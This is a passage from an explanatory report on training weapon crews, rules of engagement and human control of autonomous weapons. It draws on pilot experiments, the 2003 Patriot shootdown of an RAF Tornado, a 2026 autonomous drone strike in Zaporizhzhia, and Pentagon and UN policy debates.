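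Ten pilots knew during practice which failure to expect, and they repeated near-identical flights before moving to the next problem. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the problems and varied details such as the wind, the timing and which engine failed. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong, and learned what it was after the first flight of each pair. They took longer to identify some of the failures during practice.

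The test then took place at an airport the pilots had not used before. One engine gradually lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each problem separately but had never landed with both. At low speed, too much power from the good engine could roll the aircraft out of control.

| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
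| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at the critical speed (lower is safer) | 19% | 56% |
| Average time to identify the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |
| Average time to identify the rudder failure | 10.9 s | 24.1 s |

The difference in landings is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few pilots, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points. The practice lasted only half an hour and the test followed soon afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last a month.

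The varied group did not identify the engine failure any sooner. It seemed to identify the rudder fault sooner, but only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named that fault aloud, and the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The training mainly changed what pilots did once they knew they had a problem. That is less help to a weapon operator who has 20 seconds in total to recognise a problem and respond.

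Varied practice also made no clear difference when pilots faced a problem unrelated to the training. When the speed indicator began to show a false value, the varied group took 118 seconds to identify the fault and the other group took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pilots had apparently learned how uneven engine power affects an aircraft, but not how to deal with surprises in general.

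More recent work supports practice with urgent events, though less directly, because it did not compare types of training. In *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity*, Peng, Niu and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trainee pilots an instrument failure and a stall in a familiar single-engine simulator. Flying errors were 14% higher in the stall, which needed immediate action. Urgency had a stronger effect on 25 trainees in a less familiar twin-engine simulator, where the urgent event was an engine failure. Familiarity may have reduced the effect in the first group, but the emergencies also differed.

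Peng and colleagues also note that earlier findings on the effects of surprise are mixed. In one study, fewer pilots landed successfully after an unexpected engine failure than after an expected one. Another study found no significant difference between expected and unexpected events.

### Why might variety work better than repetition?

In a repeated drill, the trainee knows the answer before the problem appears. When the details change between exercises, the trainee has to find the features that stay the same, which are usually the ones that matter. Mixing different problems also stops the trainee from assuming the last solution will work again.

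This fits Klein's theory that experienced commanders act by matching a situation to a familiar pattern. A commander who has seen many versions of a problem has more patterns to draw on and more practice at noticing a mismatch. The Dutch experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the experiment changed the predictability, details and order of the problems at once. Any one of these changes could have produced most of the benefit.

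Repetition is still useful for the response itself, because an operator who has decided to stop an engagement shouldn't have to search for the command. Driskell and Johnston include overlearning (practising a skill well beyond mastery) among the techniques for stress training.

### From pilots to weapon crews

A Patriot instructor could apply the same idea to the false missile tracks of 2003 by running a set of exercises in which the computer reports a missile every time.

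| Exercise | What is really there | Radars reporting a missile | State at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A missile | Two | Automatic, launchers ready |
| 2 | Nothing, because interference has affected both radars | Two | Automatic, launchers on standby |
| 3 | A missile | One | Semi-automatic, launchers ready |
| 4 | A friendly jet with broken IFF | One | Automatic, launchers ready |

A crew that relied on the computer's label would always fire, and one that counted radars would be wrong in exercises 2 and 3. To get all four right, the crew would have to check whether the track moved like a missile and ask for independent information. It would also have to notice the mode, because ordering the launchers to ready in exercise 2 would start an attack.

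Exercises like these could make crews so used to false alarms that they hesitate over real missiles. Half of the tracks in the table are false, but in a real battle the figure might be one in a hundred. Instructors should therefore score how well a crew tells real missiles from false tracks, not just how often it holds fire.

The evidence that such a course might work comes from pilots, and it may not apply to weapon operators. Pilots can feel an aircraft respond and keep correcting it, whereas a weapon operator may make a single decision from symbols on a screen and learn that it was wrong only after the missile hits. The Dutch pilots also flew alone, without checklists or air traffic control, but in a weapon crew somebody has to recognise the problem and then persuade the others.

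Some direct evidence comes from the military. Patriot crews in tests have trouble when events depart from the script, much as Casner's pilots did, and TADMUS reported gains from training naval teams. It is therefore reasonable to expect varied practice to improve a weapon crew's decisions, though there is much less reason to expect it to save the crew many seconds.

### What if nobody can rehearse the event?

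One objection is that the worst failures are the ones no instructor has thought of. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) accept this in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Advanced aircraft can get into too many states for a checklist to cover each one, and as automation improves, the remaining surprises will probably be rarer and less alike. Hancock and colleagues therefore want pilots to learn to solve problems flexibly.

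If ten things can go wrong with a weapon, separately or together, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible combinations. At 20 minutes each, a crew would need 341 hours to practise them all. Practising each fault alone and every pair would take 55 exercises, or about 18 hours, which is feasible but still covers only the ten faults already identified.

The Dutch pilots showed no general problem-solving skill when the speed indicator failed. A more modest aim than building that skill is to teach crews how the weapon works, so that they can reason about cases they haven't practised. Hawley argues that operators of highly automated systems need a deep understanding of how the algorithms determine what the system does. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, for example, the tactical director might have needed only to remember what readying the launchers would do, without having rehearsed that particular false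 track.

Even this knowledge helps only if there is time to use it.

### Staying ready through quiet watches

Hawley's answer to General Vane's question is that it's unrealistic to expect operators to stay alert for long periods, because staying alert is hard mental work when nothing happens. Training can improve how operators respond once they notice something, but it can't keep them attentive to an uneventful screen all day.

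Operators also lose skills when automation does the work. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. A flurry of alerts made the situation very hard to understand, but the accident also raised concern that pilots were losing skills because automation left them so few difficult situations to handle.

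Regular simulator sessions are the usual remedy. Hawley doubts they are enough, because extreme situations are hard to simulate and routine sessions don't always maintain the skills those situations demand. How often crews practise may matter as much as what they practise. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of operators can handle an off-script failure just after a session, and that 10% of those who still have this ability lose it each month. The share who can handle the failure falls to 81% after one month and 48% after six.

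Patriot has a built-in training function, so crews could practise on the weapon's own console during some of the quiet hours. But this risks confusing training and combat modes, the kind of mistake that killed a Taiwanese fishing captain in 2016, and Hawley's team found the built-in function poorly suited to developing expertise. Separate training devices avoid the confusion, although someone else then has to stand watch.

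Training doesn't help much if operators soon change jobs. If an operator needs three years to become competent and the Army moves them after two, the unit never has a competent operator, however good its simulators are.

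## What can rules of engagement settle before the weapon is switched on?

Rules of engagement let commanders make part of the decision to fire in advance, when they have hours to think instead of seconds. The rules can settle who may fire, at what, and how sure a crew has to be, but they can't correct a wrong identification. In March 2003 a Patriot crew in Kuwait followed its rules for an incoming missile, but the object was a British Tornado jet, and both people on board died.

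The evidence on how these rules work comes from incidents like this one. The experiments on automation and time pressure varied deadlines, displays and advice, but did not compare groups with different rules about when to fire.

### Who may fire, and at what?

Before firing at aircraft, batteries often need permission from a higher headquarters, which knows more about friendly flights. Commanders tend to give them more freedom to fire at ballistic missiles, which leave little time to ask.

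The US military's standing rules allow force in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent one. If senior authorities have declared an enemy force hostile, troops may also attack any member of it they identify, whatever that person is doing. Hostile intent is the hardest of the three to judge in seconds because troops must predict what the other side will do. On the Vincennes, Captain Rogers inferred it from an aircraft's course, its radio silence and a false report that it was descending.

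Self-defence is an exception to almost every restriction. American commanders always have the right and the duty to defend their unit, even when other orders forbid firing. This matters a great deal for an air defence battery because many of its targets might be heading for its own crew.

The rules also have to cover aircraft that a crew can't identify. American air defence doctrine does this with three weapons control orders.

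| Order | What the crew may fire at | An unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not positively identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only targets positively identified as hostile | The crew may not fire |
| Weapons hold | Only targets it must attack in self-defence, or on a formal order | The crew may not fire unless it is under attack |

In effect, a crew under "weapons free" treats an unidentified aircraft as an enemy. Suppose that 200 aircraft fly past a battery, 180 of them friendly and 20 hostile, and the crew positively identifies 171 of the friendly aircraft and 12 of the hostile ones. Under "weapons free" it fires at all 20 hostile aircraft and the 9 friendly ones it couldn't identify. Under "weapons tight" it fires only at the 12 it identified as hostile. The looser order therefore leads the crew to fire at 8 more enemies, but also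 at 9 friends.

If the enemy sends only two aircraft, a "weapons free" order still gets nine friendly aircraft shot down and stops, on average, less than one additional enemy aircraft. The better order therefore depends on how many enemy aircraft are present. A commander can estimate that number the day before more easily than a crew can during an attack. Commanders can also decide in advance how much worse it is to shoot down a friendly jet than to miss a missile, so that operators don't have to make that judgment at the console.

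A commander can set different rules for different kinds of target, such as "weapons hold" for aircraft while batteries remain free to engage ballistic missiles. The crew then has to know what an object is before it knows which rule applies, and in Patriot the computer classifies the object first. If the computer classifies a jet as a missile, the jet loses the protection the rules give aircraft.

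Crews also need to know what an order to stop covers. In American air defence doctrine, a crew given "cease fire" stops shooting but lets missiles already in flight continue. On "hold fire", the crew also stops those missiles if it can. "Weapons hold" sounds similar but only limits what the crew may fire at next, so somebody trying to save a friendly jet from a missile already in flight needs to say "hold fire".

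### The loss of the Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, reports that the second jet had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crew members instantly.

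The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight towards them. They queried it with IFF and got no reply. The track met all the computer's criteria for such a missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at one in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

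*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its procedures and rules. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the jet's IFF transponder, the device that sends the coded reply. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it counted the rules themselves among the causes. The board listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

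| Factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet |
| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that looked like a missile |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms |
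| The battery's isolation | Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| The battery's IFF | It could send encrypted queries, but it lacked the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about |
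| Routes and airspace | The procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach |
| Instructions to aircrew | Those on flying without IFF were misleading |

All eight probably existed before the Tornado appeared on the crew's screen. Planners, programmers and instructors had weeks or years to correct most of them before the crew faced a one-minute decision.

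The missing codes may have mattered less than the board thought, because if the power failure completely disabled the Tornado's IFF, the IFF would not have answered a query in the simpler mode either.

The fault in the jet was also detectable. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode before the engines started and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew couldn't use it because they didn't know about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. Either measure might have revealed the problem long before the Tornado came near the Patriot battery.

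### Could different rules have saved it?

None of the three weapons control orders would have protected the Tornado. "Weapons free" allows the shot. Under "weapons tight", the computer's classification would probably have counted as positive identification of a hostile missile. "Weapons hold", the strictest order, still allows self-defence.

A rule telling crews to use as much of the available minute as they safely could before firing might have helped. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. But a crew that waits may have time for only one attempt at a real missile. If each attempt succeeds 80% of the time, two attempts stop 96% of missiles (1 − 0.2²) and one stops 80%.

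The board also wanted much narrower classification criteria, based on the weapons that Iraq was known to have. An invented example shows why. Suppose that friendly aircraft fly past the batteries 5,000 times, and that on one flight in 1,000 the aircraft has a dead IFF and a flight path that fits the criteria. The computer then reports five false missiles. If Iraq fires one real anti-radiation missile in the same period, the chance that any given report is real is

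1 / (1 + 5) ≈ 17%

If narrower criteria fit only one flight in 10,000, the expected number of false missiles drops to 0.5 and the chance rises to

1 / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 67%

This assumes that the narrower criteria would still catch the real missile. They might not if Iraq had acquired a type that nobody expected.

### Taking away Patriot's authority to fire

After a Patriot also shot down the Navy F/A-18 in April, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without its permission. That gave the final decision to people who knew more about friendly flights. But if the batteries kept their right to self-defence, as they would under "weapons hold", a crew could still have fired at a friendly aircraft it mistook for an incoming missile, as happened with the Tornado.

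Having to ask for permission mainly hampers defence against ballistic missiles. The hypothetical crews described earlier have a median response time of 12 seconds, and 97% of them act within 30 seconds. If asking for permission takes 15 of those 30 seconds, only 67% can still act in time. If it takes 25 seconds, only 4% can.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on what information the higher headquarters has. In the F/A-18 case, the battalion's command post also classified the false track as a missile, so asking it would have taken time without providing a real check. An air force centre with flight plans and its own radar picture could have done better.

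A permission rule also needs an exception that lets batteries fire without permission if they lose contact. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 had this authority a day later, when it was cut off from the command post and saw 15 apparent missiles on its screens. Its officers held fire, but the exception had left the decision to them when they had the least information.

Nobody can tell from the wartime record how much the withdrawal reduced protection. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the whole war, and only nine were against ballistic missiles, too few to compare the periods before and after. The Army's later Weapon Safe feature is a less restrictive safeguard, because it requires an operator's consent but does not require the battery to ask anyone else.

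### A strike with every decision made before launch

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Hindustan Times, drawing on a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had launched them towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. As one approached, its software chose a target, most likely the station's propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them.

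Investigators found Nvidia minicomputers, which sell from $249, inside two of the drones. The computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images the drones used to navigate and the code that specified what to attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

The operators chose the area, the time and the kind of object to attack, and could change none of these after launch. But a link to the drone might not have changed the outcome. If the software did pick the propane tanks, it picked the sort of target its makers had trained it to find, and the drone then flew inaccurately. An operator watching by video might not have seen that it was off course until the last few seconds.

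Before launch, the operators had a better chance to prevent the deaths, because a map would have shown homes near the petrol station. International humanitarian law requires parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The operators had no link to the drone, so they had to make all of those judgements in advance.

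Armies have strong reasons to give up the radio link to a drone. Both sides jam radio so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before reaching a target. A drone without a link is immune to this jamming and doesn't reveal its operator's location. A rule that every drone must be able to receive a stop command would therefore make many drones easier to defeat.

Limits set before launch can also go out of date. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the attack is responsible if they hit the wrong thing.

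The problem grows quickly with time. A tank that can travel at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2.5 kilometres of its starting point after five minutes, and anywhere within 10 kilometres after 20 minutes. The area it could be in grows from about 20 square kilometres to about 314, and the drones would probably meet many more vehicles that nobody had considered. Limits set in advance work best for targets that cannot move, or for flights that last only a few minutes.

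### Should people decide earlier, or keep the power to stop?

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) for keeping an operator who can intervene. He reasons that a faulty autonomous weapon can repeat a mistake until someone stops it, so the potential damage depends on how long that takes. For example, if a weapon fires at a false target every 10 seconds and its operator stops it 24 seconds after the first shot, it will have fired three times. Four weapons running the same faulty software would have fired 12 times. A person who has to approve each shot has a chance to stop after the first.

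Scharre's evidence includes the Patriot shootdowns and the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost about $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The Knight case shows how fast an automated mistake can grow, but neither case shows that people will stop one in time. Knight's staff were at work throughout, and the Patriot crews did not prevent the first wrong shot. The 15 false missiles of April 2003 are better evidence for Scharre's argument, because the officers who held fire had learned from the previous day's accident and may have prevented several more. Operators may be more useful for stopping a repeated error than for catching it the first time.

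A limit set in advance can also contain such a failure. A launcher loaded with two missiles can fire only two by mistake before someone reloads it, however slowly its operator reacts, but it can also stop only two real attacks.

Hawley warns of a "dangerous middle ground", in which a machine does enough to make its operators passive but not well enough to manage without them. Patriot in 2003 fits this description, as do the experiments in which people recovered less well from failures when automation had been choosing the actions. The idea is less helpful for deciding whether to give humans more control or less. More human control takes time that a crew under ballistic missile attack doesn't have. Full automation would have removed the officers who refused to fire at the 15 tracks. Hawley proposes expert crews, which would leave the weapon in the middle ground but are meant to make it less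 dangerous there.

Bode and Watts think human control over air defence weapons is often only nominal, and the Tornado's loss strongly supports their view. The Patriot crew had mostly nominal control because it knew little about the airspace around it, had been trained to trust the computer, and was using classification criteria far too broad for that war. But ten days later another Patriot battery, with more time, checked the speed of an apparent missile and held fire. That crew had real control over the same kind of weapon, so control can't depend on the weapon alone.

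*Redefining Human Control* (2018) argues that debates about autonomous weapons concentrate too much on the moment of firing. Its author, Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, wants people to exercise control throughout the targeting process, with more of the decision made earlier. He draws on American operations in which people at the trigger misidentified civilians or friendly forces. The British inquiry supports his argument, since the crew inherited most of the causes it listed. But studies of accidents leave out the occasions when a final check prevented one, so they tend to understate what the person at the trigger contributes. Early decisions also fail to protect people when they are made badly, as the Zaporizhzhia strike shows.

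Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, doubts that having a human at the trigger is an advantage. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, while real soldiers are prone to fear, anger, fatigue and bias. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had the wrong altitude for the aircraft even though the ship's computer had the correct one. Rieger and Manzey's participants also did worse with an automated aid than the aid would have done alone.

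Heller's evidence, though, is mainly psychological research on how people fail, which can't show that a machine would do better in the same situation. Patriot's computer had no fear or anger when it classified the Tornado as a missile, but its criteria had been written by people with ordinary human weaknesses.

A more useful comparison is between a machine alone and the same machine with someone who can stop it. Suppose that a weapon starts 1,000 engagements, 10 of them against friendly aircraft. An operator stops 4 of those 10, but also stops 20 attacks on real missiles. If shooting down a friend is five times as bad as letting a missile through, the operator's contribution is

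4 × 5 − 20 × 1 = 0

and the operator might as well not be there. If it is ten times as bad, the operator does more good than harm, and if the two are equally bad, the operator does more harm than good. To settle the dispute for a real weapon, researchers would have to count both kinds of intervention, including the ones that wrongly stopped a good shot. Accident inquiries rarely look for those.

Much of the disagreement is about which failures people expect. Limits set in advance take no time to apply in combat, but they only cover failures that someone foresaw. An operator can respond to an unforeseen failure if the link is working and there is enough time to notice the problem.

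### What the official rules require

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive accepts both approaches. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If a weapon can't do so, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Before development begins, senior reviewers must check that the weapon meets this requirement and that its design and the plans for its use account for the risk to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

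The requirement would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot missile hit the object the crew had chosen, at about the time and place they intended. A weapon can break off an attack when it detects that it has left its area or run out of time, but confidently misidentifying a target triggers neither limit.

The directive also does not require constant control. Operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they might do before launch. Companies and armed forces sometimes keep more human control than the technology needs. Tan gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to attack with an operator only supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target.

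The Pentagon may be moving the other way. In April 2026 it approved new targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine contrasts this with current practice, in which a human initiates actions, so the change resembles a move from semi-automatic to automatic mode. The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

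The deadline has passed, but no updated directive appears to be public. In the June 2026 letter, Gallego asked the defence secretary how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators.

Existing international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, then met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do next.

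The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal treaty negotiations without success, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible.

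The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricts the rest. The treaty would need to define "unpredictable", because any weapon can surprise an operator who doesn't know it well, and Patriot crews in 2003 were surprised by rules that engineers had written out in full. The treaty could ban air defence systems that many countries rely on if the definition is too broad, or might allow the kind of drone that hit Zaporizhzhia if it is too narrow.

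Enforcement would also be difficult. A drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator chooses the target, and differ only in its software. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could tell which kind they had because the computer in the wreckage was unencrypted.
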